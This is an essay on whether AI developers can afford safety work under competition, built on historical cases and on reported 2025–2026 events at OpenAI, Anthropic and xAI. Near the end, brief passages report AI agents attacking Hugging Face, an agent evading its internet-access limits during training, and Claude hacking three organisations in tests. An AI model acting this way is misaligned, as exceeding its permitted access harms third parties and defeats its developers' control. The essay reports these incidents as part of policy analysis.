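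An example with invented figures shows what the air force was giving up. Suppose an experienced pilot who flies ten sorties a month spends nine months training four new pilots, then returns to combat. He misses 90 sorties. The new pilots together fly 40 a month, so they make up for his absence about 11 months after he started teaching. Germany fought on for much longer than that after the Stalingrad airlift began, almost two and a half years. But if the new pilots survive for only two months on average, they fly 80 sorties, fewer than their instructor missed. Cutting training hours could therefore mean that new pilots died before they had made up for the sorties lost in training them.

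Japan made a similar mistake. Its navy entered the war with superb pilots but had trained very few, because its leaders hoped early victories would persuade the United States to negotiate. It usually kept veterans in combat until they died or were too badly hurt to fly, whereas the Americans regularly sent experienced pilots home to teach. As losses mounted, Japan trained more pilots but gave each of them less training. When the two navies' carriers fought in the Philippine Sea in June 1944, some Japanese air groups had trained for only two to six months, while their American opponents typically had two years of training and more than 300 flying hours. Japan lost over 200 carrier aircraft on the first day, and the United States lost about 30.

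The American army trained about 193,000 pilots between 1939 and 1945. By 1944 it had more than it needed and began to cut the programme. Cutting then was much safer than cutting during a shortage, because the army already had trained crews in reserve.

Germany was not always free to choose how much to train its pilots. Fuel was scarce even before Allied bombers attacked its synthetic petrol plants in 1944, and after those attacks Germany could not have given every pupil 240 hours. American pupils had plenty of fuel and safe skies. The decision to strip the German schools in 1942 is better evidence, because Germany still had alternatives then, although they might have meant giving up the attempt to supply an entire army by air.

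A developer that assigns all its senior safety researchers to release testing makes a similar choice, because it leaves nobody to teach their successors.

### The V-2 and the German bomb

In 1936 the German army approved the idea of the V-2, a missile meant to carry a one-ton warhead 270 kilometres. The first successful flight came in October 1942, and the army began firing V-2s at cities in September 1944. It launched about 3,000, which killed several thousand people without changing the course of the war. A larger number of concentration camp prisoners died in the brutal conditions in which they built the missiles and the underground factory.

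The essay from the Hoover Institution puts the cost of the V-2 at the equivalent of 25,000 fighter aircraft, for a missile that could not reliably hit a target of 75 square miles. It presents the rocket as one of several desperate attempts to catch up after Germany had neglected research. That order of events is wrong, because the programme was already three years old when the war began. Germany would have done better to stop this very long project than to keep it going.

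Germany probably lost less than the figure of 25,000 fighters suggests, since by 1944 it lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use all the fighters it was building. But the engineers, workers and materials had other uses.

The programme survived partly because its supporters gave Hitler and the army bad information. When the war started, its leader, Walter Dornberger, got urgent status for the missile by agreeing to have it ready by September 1941 instead of 1943. His superiors later moved the target to May 1941. Neufeld thinks these dates were unrealistic from the start. Dornberger also warned that other countries were developing long-range missiles. He had no intelligence to support his claims about a large American programme, and he treated the lack of news about the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard as a sign of secret work. His warnings resemble the mistaken fears about nuclear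 weapons that Belfield describes.

Hitler's doubts were reasonable at this stage. He asked why the army should build a factory for a weapon it had never tested, and in 1941 the programme got top priority for development but a lower one for the factory. If the factory had opened on time, it would have stood idle for years until a missile was ready to produce. It was sensible to defer the most expensive stage until the research had succeeded, even if the research itself should have been cancelled.

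After the war, both the United States and the Soviet Union used the V-2 as the starting point for their own missiles, so the lasting value of the research went to Germany's former enemies. This would matter much less with safety research, since a rival that adopted it would build less dangerous models.

Germany made a better decision about the atomic bomb. In the winter of 1941–42, after its advance on Moscow failed, the army reviewed whether its nuclear research would produce anything useful soon. The scientists could promise nothing for several years, so the army handed the work to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Speer, who concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Speer supported a small programme to build a reactor instead.

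The American government had similar information and made the opposite decision. In March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that he had sped up work on a "possible powerful explosive" in every way he could (Bush 1942, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). Americans estimated at the time that a bomb would be ready in 1944. Because nobody knew the best way to produce the bomb material, the programme built plants for several methods at once. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

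Even if Germany had started a full programme in 1942 and matched the American pace, it would have finished too late. This is the strongest wartime case for dropping a long project. But Speer's decision also kept a small group of physicists at work, which would have made it easier to expand the programme if the war had lasted longer. The United States could take a bigger risk that the bomb would be finished too late because it cost less than 1 per cent of American war spending. The same project would have taken a much larger share of Germany's economy, which was smaller and under Allied bombing.

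### Planning for a date or for decades

In April 1950, eight months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American officials led by Paul Nitze completed a secret report called NSC-68. NSC-68 estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. It treated 1954 as the year of maximum danger and called for a rapid military build-up before then. President Truman hesitated over the cost until the Korean War began in June. Annual military spending then rose from about $13 billion to about $50 billion by 1953.

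Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, refused to plan for peak military strength by 1954. He expected the rivalry with the Soviet Union to last for decades and feared that rushing to meet that date would weaken the economy. His government cut the army from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to about 1.1 million in 1955, and military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output to about 10 per cent over the next few years. But he continued to invest in projects with long lead times, including intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and spy satellites.

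The Soviet Union did not attack in 1954, and the Cold War lasted until about 1990. An army equipped for the year of maximum danger would have had to replace most of its weapons several times before the Cold War ended. Eisenhower's assumption was much closer to what happened.

NSC-68 still had a reasonable argument. It called for the country to be ready by 1954, when it predicted the danger would be greatest, but it did not predict that the contest would end then. The build-up also supplied the war in Korea. A developer that timed its safety work in this way and misjudged the year could spend everything on preparations that are out of date when the danger arrives.

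Eisenhower saved money by replacing some soldiers with the threat of nuclear retaliation. The American stock of warheads grew from little more than 1,000 in 1953 to over 18,000 in 1960, which probably increased the harm that an accident or a misunderstanding could cause. No nuclear war followed, but we cannot infer from that how high the catastrophe hazard was. A developer might likewise keep its budget sustainable for years by relying on something cheap and dangerous, such as letting poorly tested models supervise one another.

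### Limits of the evidence

The losing countries were also poorer. In 1942 the Allied economies produced about twice as much as those of Germany, Japan and their partners. The United States could build factories, train pilots, fund research and fight at the same time, so its long-term investments were partly a result of its wealth. Better pilot training probably would not have won Germany the war. The fairest comparisons are between choices that one country made with the same resources, such as Germany's decisions to continue the V-2 and to limit its nuclear programme.

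The cases are not independent either. The same German leaders made the decisions about pilots, jets and rockets, and the same shortages of fuel and metal affected all three. The American bomb project grew out of Bush's research office. Counting every programme as a separate test will therefore make a reader too confident in the result.

Much of the testimony comes from people with a reputation to protect. Dornberger's memoirs blamed Hitler's doubts for delaying the V-2, and historians repeated this for decades until Neufeld checked it against the documents. Gross and Sampat warn that the leaders of the American research office had their own aims for science policy when they wrote the office's history. Historians also study successful programmes more than the modest projects cancelled in 1940, which might have been more valuable than anyone knows.

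The most serious limitation of the wartime comparison is that these governments were mainly trying to make weapons, and it is much easier to tell whether a weapon works than whether a safety method does. A general can see whether a rocket flies and how far from the target it lands. A safety method can also be useful even if it arrives late, whereas a bomb finished after the armistice is too late for the war. Submarines and spacecraft are closer to the developer's problem, because a failure could kill the crew while a rival was ahead.

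## Whether safety spending costs a competitor its position

A developer that keeps fifteen researchers on a two-year safety study can't be sure how the study will affect its competitive position. The study might slow its releases enough for a rival to overtake it. It might make no difference, because fifteen people are a small part of the workforce and most customers choose a model for reasons other than safety. Or it might put the company ahead, by preventing an accident that would stop releases for months or by giving a hospital reason to trust its models. Formal models of AI races assume that safety work slows development, so they can't help decide between these possibilities.

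There are too few leading AI developers for a statistical comparison. Economists have studied airlines, factories and mines instead, because those industries have many firms and enough accidents to count.

### How pressure affects safety

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (operating profit as a share of revenue). She used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident could not explain a lower margin. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

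Profitable airlines might be safer only because they are better managed. Rose checked this by comparing each airline with its own record in other years, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. The link was clearest for small airlines and absent for the largest, perhaps because regulators watched the largest more closely. However, the main estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero.

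In a later study, described by Brigham Young University, Madsen looked at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent. A manager who is close to a target has the most to gain from a small saving. If AI companies behave the same way, two competitors would be most tempted to trim safety checks when they are almost level.

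Factories also become more dangerous when money is short. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched government injury records from 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 American companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by about 22 percentage points, injuries were 5.6 per cent higher the following year. The average workplace had about four injuries a year per hundred employees, so the increase was roughly one more injury for every 430 employees.

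Heavy machinery could explain that result, since it injures people and also makes good security for a loan. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore examined three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home at a lower tax rate. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose loans fell due at the time. Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses. Injuries broadly fell when cash came in and rose when it ran short. The oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies, but any other explanation would have to fit all three events. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain more control, the pressure to cut costs makes work more dangerous for ordinary employees.

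Leading AI developers are usually short of time rather than money, and the two shortages can have opposite effects. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated them by studying American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. When the price of a mine's metal rose, the mine became richer but had substantially more injuries and more breaches of safety rules. An hour spent on safety means more lost revenue when the ore is worth more. When a mine received extra cash but the value of its output stayed the same, injuries fell.

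A developer in a race, like a mine during a price boom, loses more than usual from each month of delay. Extra investment might therefore do little to protect the two-year study unless the company also stopped managers from calling the researchers away whenever a release was late.

### Whether safer firms fall behind

A company's competitive position clearly affects its safety. It is harder to test whether safety affects its competitive position, because companies that choose to be safe differ from others in many ways. California's workplace regulator made such a test possible by randomly selecting some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not selected.

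Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. The inspections did not appear to harm the firms. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, but that difference is about five firms and could easily be chance.

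| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

This study is the best evidence that safety can improve without a firm losing its position. The comparison also resembles one competitor taking precautions alone, since the uninspected firms in the same industry and region had no inspector telling them what to fix. But the estimate for sales is too imprecise to settle the matter. An inspection could have cost a firm 8 per cent of its sales without the study detecting it, and a loss that large would matter in a close contest.

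Levine also calculated that an inspection saved an employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of this comes from the injury costs the study measured. The rest relies on a survey in which executives estimated that every dollar of direct cost leads to another two to five dollars in lost production and other disruption.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was 6.1 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation in its injury rate. Injuries may reduce a company's value because employees demand higher pay for dangerous work and accidents interrupt production. But poor management could cause both the injuries and the low value, and Cohn and Wardlaw do not claim to have ruled this out.

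The main evidence on the other side is *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, by Mark Pagell and colleagues, which covers more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those that provided a safe workplace were less likely to survive. According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, organisations with injury claims lasted up to 56 per cent longer than those without, and most of the research team had expected the opposite.

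The researchers counted serious injuries and did not observe what anyone spent, so their finding does not prove that safety spending drove firms out of business. Having more work may cause a firm to have more accidents and also help it survive. The researchers tried to account for this by adjusting for growth, staff turnover and output per worker, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the California firms were small, with 34 employees on average. In Oregon, organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having injuries, and high claims were more likely to harm firms that were small, young or growing quickly. The benefit of being unsafe went mainly to large, old organisations, which could best afford precautions. An AI developer has thousands of employees but is young and growing quickly, so it is hard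 to say which group it resembles.

Employers recover part of what they spend on preventing injuries, because safer workplaces have lower insurance costs and keep more of their workers. An AI developer recovers much less of the benefit when it prevents harm to strangers. So even if workplace safety always paid for itself, AI safety might not.

### Testers that compete for customers

Outside evaluators also compete with one another, and a company that hires one may prefer a good result to an accurate one. If this competition made evaluators more lenient, an AI developer could face less scrutiny even while keeping up its own safety work.

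Car owners in New York must have their vehicles' emissions tested every year at a private garage of their choice. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed about 28 million of these tests, from 11,423 garages and other sites, in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). The state fixed the price at $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. But they had a strong reason to compete by passing cars, because drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and repairs and servicing on a single car can bring in more than $2,000 a year.

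Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's age, mileage and model. Since 93 per cent of cars pass, this means that with one more competitor nearby, roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise fail passes instead.

Several comparisons suggest that competition was responsible. Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was larger for older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate because mechanics could erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test and the rules gave older cars more leeway when codes were missing. New garages were more lenient than established ones, presumably because they had few regular customers and needed more.

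Stricter standards do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. If AI models began passing a tougher safety test in the month it became compulsory, a regulator would need to know whether the models had changed or only the testing.

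Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation, because they require expert judgement and it can take years to find out whether they were right. A company that borrows money pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how competition affected ratings.

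The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share, and those ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default. When competition was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When competition was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, although the agencies used the same scale.

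Becker and Milbourn suggest that a rating agency gives honest ratings partly to protect its future profits, which new competitors reduce. The same could apply to an AI evaluator. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer will pay an evaluator $5 million over the coming years, and that the developer's model is dangerous. If the evaluator has no rivals, failing the model carries a 10 per cent risk of losing the contract, for an expected loss of $0.5 million. Passing it carries a 5 per cent risk of a scandal that destroys the evaluator's whole business, worth $20 million, for an expected loss of $1 million, so honesty is cheaper. If rivals enter, the developer has a 50 per cent chance of leaving after a bad result, and the evaluator's business is worth only $10 million. With the risk of scandal still at 5 per cent, failing the model now has an expected loss of $2.5 million, compared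 with $0.5 million for passing it.

The evidence on credit ratings is disputed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways, and those changes could explain the finding. Becker and Milbourn tested and rejected several such explanations, but *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and did not confirm the link. The emissions study is more convincing because it covers far more tests and includes sites that had no customers to lose.

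It also suggests that a fixed fee would not be enough to keep AI evaluators honest. New York's garages received the same fee whether a car passed or failed, and still had a reason to please the driver. A regulator could remove that reason by choosing the evaluator itself. Some developers may want accurate results because they use them to decide what to fix, whereas few drivers want to learn that their car pollutes. But a developer that needs a pass to release a model has much the same reason as a driver to prefer a lenient evaluator.

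### Texas City and the 737 MAX

Statistical studies show small average changes in common accidents. Rare disasters can affect a company's position much more, and official investigations describe how they happened.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. Hot liquid escaped from an old vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its final report in 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure to produce had all weakened safety at the refinery.

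BP had ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent after it merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, at the end of 1998. It asked for another 25 per cent cut for 2005. The refinery's central training staff fell from 28 people in 1997 to eight in 2004. On the morning of the explosion, one operator was watching the controls of three units, on his twenty-ninth consecutive day of 12-hour shifts. The refinery had also passed up several chances to replace the vent stack with a flare, which would have burned the escaping material safely.

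The refinery seemed to be getting safer in 2004, when its recorded injury rate was the lowest in its history. But that rate mostly reflected common accidents such as falls, so managers could learn very little from it about the risk of an explosion. A developer could make the same mistake by treating a falling number of rude or incorrect answers as evidence that its model has no hidden aims.

The Board put the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion. BP made a profit of about $22 billion that year, so it could absorb the loss, and it remained one of the world's largest oil companies. Six years passed between the first round of cuts and the explosion. A manager who left after four years could have taken credit for the savings before the damage became visible.

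Boeing's losses were much greater. In December 2010, its main competitor, Airbus, announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of its existing 737 that it could finish sooner than a new design. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered a system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

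In September 2020, Democratic majority staff on the House Transportation Committee published a report on the 737 MAX crashes. It described Boeing's efforts to keep up with Airbus, and noted that managers had put a clock in a conference room to count down to the programme's next milestones. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The company continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds.

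The report also criticised the system for approving aircraft. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey of those employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. They were a more extreme case than New York's garages, because they worked for the company they were checking.

The MAX could not carry passengers in the United States for 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. Boeing delivered 380 commercial aircraft in 2019, down from 806 the year before, while Airbus delivered 863. Designing MCAS to use two sensors and telling pilots about it would probably have taken much less than 20 months. But developing the MAX quickly had commercial benefits. Boeing had taken about 5,000 orders for it by the end of 2018, and some of those customers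 might have gone to Airbus if the wait had been longer.

### Apollo 1 and SUBSAFE

The American space programme stopped to fix its spacecraft during the race to the Moon and still won. On 27 January 1967, three astronauts died when fire broke out in their spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's review board reported in April that the cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure and many materials that burned easily. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to open. The board also found that workmanship was poor and that nobody had classified the rehearsal as dangerous.

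NASA did not launch another crew until October 1968, more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. It redesigned the hatch so that astronauts could open it in seconds, replaced many of the flammable materials and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline.

The halt delayed the programme less than it appears to have. NASA kept flying rockets without crews, including the first test flight of the Saturn V in November 1967. The lunar lander was also behind schedule, so resuming crewed flights sooner might not have brought the landing forward by much. An AI developer could similarly suspend only the dangerous part of its work and continue the rest.

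The Soviet Union also had setbacks. A cosmonaut died when Soyuz 1 crashed in April 1967, and no other Soviet crew flew until October 1968. The Soviet Moon rocket then failed on both its launches before the American landing. NASA's halt shows that a competitor can stop for safety and still win, but NASA might have lost if the Soviet Union had been ready.

In April 1963, the US nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and that the crew could not restore power or empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Within two months, the US Navy had begun SUBSAFE, a permanent programme to make sure submarines could keep water out and recover if some got in.

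SUBSAFE is strict, but it covers only the hull, the pipes and other parts exposed to the sea, and the systems that bring a flooding submarine to the surface. For each part it covers, the Navy needs documents proving that the material, the work and the tests met the standard. The engineers who set the technical rules do not report to the manager responsible for the budget and schedule, and separate staff check that everyone has followed the rules.

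In 2003, an admiral told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It had lost only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. The comparison overstates the programme's effect, because losses had already become much rarer, with only three of the 16 coming after the Second World War. Better designs and more experience would probably have prevented some later losses even without SUBSAFE.

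The SUBSAFE rules delayed several attack submarines already under construction. Even so, the United States completed its planned fleet of 41 missile submarines in 1967. The Soviet navy lost at least four submarines between 1968 and 1989. The United States kept its lead at sea despite the delays, although a country with a smaller budget might have found them harder to manage.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

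Officials investigated the Texas City refinery explosion and the 737 MAX crashes because people died. A company that cut its safety budget, overtook a competitor and had no accident would not attract an investigation. These cases can therefore show how cuts lead to disasters, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

Looking only at companies that had disasters can make cuts to safety spending look reckless even when they are profitable for the company. Suppose 100 companies cut their safety spending and another 100 do not, and two of the first group and one of the second have a disaster. Two of the three disasters followed cuts, but 98 of the companies that cut had no disaster. If each cut saved $3 million and a disaster cost its owner $100 million, the extra risk of 1 percentage point would cost each company $1 million on average, so cutting would be profitable. If a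 disaster also did $500 million of damage to other people, the average cost to society would be $6 million per company, twice what the cut saved.

People remember Apollo and SUBSAFE partly because the United States reached the Moon and won the Cold War. Programmes that stopped for safety and then lost their funding, or fell too far behind to recover, are less well known, so these two examples may make stopping look less risky than it is. Investigators looking back at an accident also know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Most large engineering projects, including those that turn out well, have a demanding schedule and someone who objects to it.

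### Evidence from AI developers

Some safety research has helped AI companies directly. In 2017, researchers working on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used this method to train InstructGPT, a language model, to follow instructions. In tests for OpenAI's 2022 paper on the model, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

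Most of the commercial value of this research took about five years to appear, so a developer that judged it by its results after two years would have missed that value. The method made the new models worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered much of it by mixing in some of the original training. The commercial success also attracted more money and competitors to the field, so safety research that helps a company sell its products can speed up the competition.

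Other safety work protects the public without making the product more attractive. In early 2025, Anthropic published tests of filters designed to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous help. The filters reduced the success rate of simulated attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing power. A competitor without filters could use that computing power to serve more customers or train its next model.

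These figures measure the cost of running a safeguard, not its effect on a company's market position. Nobody appears to have published a study that relates developers' safety spending to their later sales or market share. Developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety, and there are so few of them that one popular product could determine such a study's result. Anthropic's growth can't settle the question, since customers may choose its models because they write good code. It is too early to tell whether laboratories' recent pauses will have a lasting effect on their position.

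Developers could learn more by giving a new safeguard to a random half of their business customers for a month and comparing how many in each half complain, use the product less or leave. They could also ask customers who signed a large contract whether the safety tests had influenced them. Both methods would work for filters and evaluations that customers notice, but not for the two-year study, whose main benefit might be preventing an accident.

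A rough calculation shows how useful the study would have to be to cover its cost. Suppose each of the fifteen researchers costs $1 million a year, including computing power, so the two-year study costs $30 million. If the developer earns $10 billion a year, a three-month halt after a serious accident would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue. The study would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a halt by 1.2 percentage points. No existing data show whether it would. The calculation also leaves out the harm to other people and how far the developer might fall behind its rival while the fifteen researchers were not working on its releases.

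## What AI developers and governments have done under pressure

Developers do not publish figures that would show whether their safety work pays for itself, but they announce some of their decisions about it, and journalists and former employees reveal others. Some of these decisions only reorganise the work, without delaying or cutting it. For example, a developer might move fifteen researchers to other teams and ask them to continue their two-year study there. The study may still suffer if their new managers have other priorities.

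### Cuts and disputed cuts

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share.

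OpenAI said it was integrating the Superalignment team's members into its other research groups, which would make the change a reorganisation. Altman accepted that the company had much more to do on safety and said it would do it. But Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research. OpenAI had therefore cut at least part of the work, though the field kept his expertise.

OpenAI's promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023, so it would have protected the team less than it seemed to. If the company's supply had doubled every year, that fifth would have been 2.5 per cent of the total by 2026. A long-term team needs a share of each year's supply to keep up with the models it studies.

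In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from several months to a few days in some cases. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Both accounts could be true. Automation can run the same tests in much less time, but it doesn't help if a tester needs two months to think of the right question. OpenAI could have settled the matter by having a second group test some models for longer and publishing anything the quick tests had missed.

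If the report is right, competition shortened urgent checks as well, which weakens the case for cutting long-term work to put more staff on them. The developer with fifty researchers might cancel its study, move all fifty to release testing, and then find that its managers use the extra staff to release models sooner.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke left. The report came ten days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the merger was not a response to the disclosure.

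The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of that month OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the team's work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

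The two sides mostly agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to staff cuts, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. If that's right, OpenAI reorganised the work rather than cutting it. The reported reason was still commercial, as OpenAI was preparing to go public and Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests".

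Dividing the work by subject could make it harder to notice risks that span several subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to get more computing power and improve itself. Jain could prevent this if she has time to compare the specialists' findings and the authority to stop a release. Several people who might have helped her have left, including Heidecke, the ethics lead Chloé Bakalar, and Robinson, who helped draft the company's framework for dangerous capabilities.

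The accounts of Musk's company xAI are more one-sided. By early 2026 the company had lost half its founders. Two former employees told *The Verge* that it lacked safety standards. The Decoder reports that one of them accused Musk of deliberately making its model Grok less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", an explanation that does not address the claim about safety standards.

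The former employees also complained that xAI was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company trailing its competitors has a reason to drop work that does not help its next release. But the former employees' accounts do not establish how much safety work xAI did before the restructuring, so outsiders cannot tell whether it cut back a safety programme or never had much of one.

### Pauses after the summer of 2026

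After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deferred some of its work on more capable models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

The company paused again in September, stopping a training run after the agent being trained got around the limits on its internet access. It said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models when they involved tools. On 28 September it halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers were concerned about safety, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

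After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Both companies therefore stopped some evaluation to be safer, which was reasonable because several of the incidents happened during tests. But without safe tests, a developer cannot learn what a model can do. A developer that had improved its secure test environments before it needed them might have been able to keep testing.

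Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Not all of that is safety work as defined here. A more reliable service can be just as likely to help someone build a weapon. Better security can lower the catastrophe hazard more directly, for example by making a dangerous model harder to steal.

The company went further on 30 November, when its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. He said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. No incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

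News reports differ on how much else Anthropic held back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports only that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one.

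La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security from the teams that make its models more capable. It also reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Anthropic deferred capability research to give safety work more people, the reverse of the choice facing the developer with the two-year study. The move showed that a company can take those people from outside its safety teams.

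Six weeks is a significant delay for a leading developer. Amodei pointed out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had invited the evaluation group METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

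The six weeks matter much less for long-term research, because they are only 6 per cent of a two-year study. They give engineers time to repair weaknesses, and the company was using them to set up computing systems that would better protect its models from theft. The staff transfer could help long-term research if some of those moved stay after January, but Anthropic has not promised that they will.

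The delay also went beyond what Anthropic's scaling policy seems to require. Axios reported that the policy's promise to delay dangerous models lapses if Anthropic has no significant lead. If American companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic could probably have argued that it had no such lead. Its decision to delay anyway is evidence that companies don't always use every exception they write for themselves.

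The decision surprised the blogger Mowshowitz, who had studied the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares a month earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that the company would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety, and noted its claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. The prospectus had hinted at the decision, however. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), it disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

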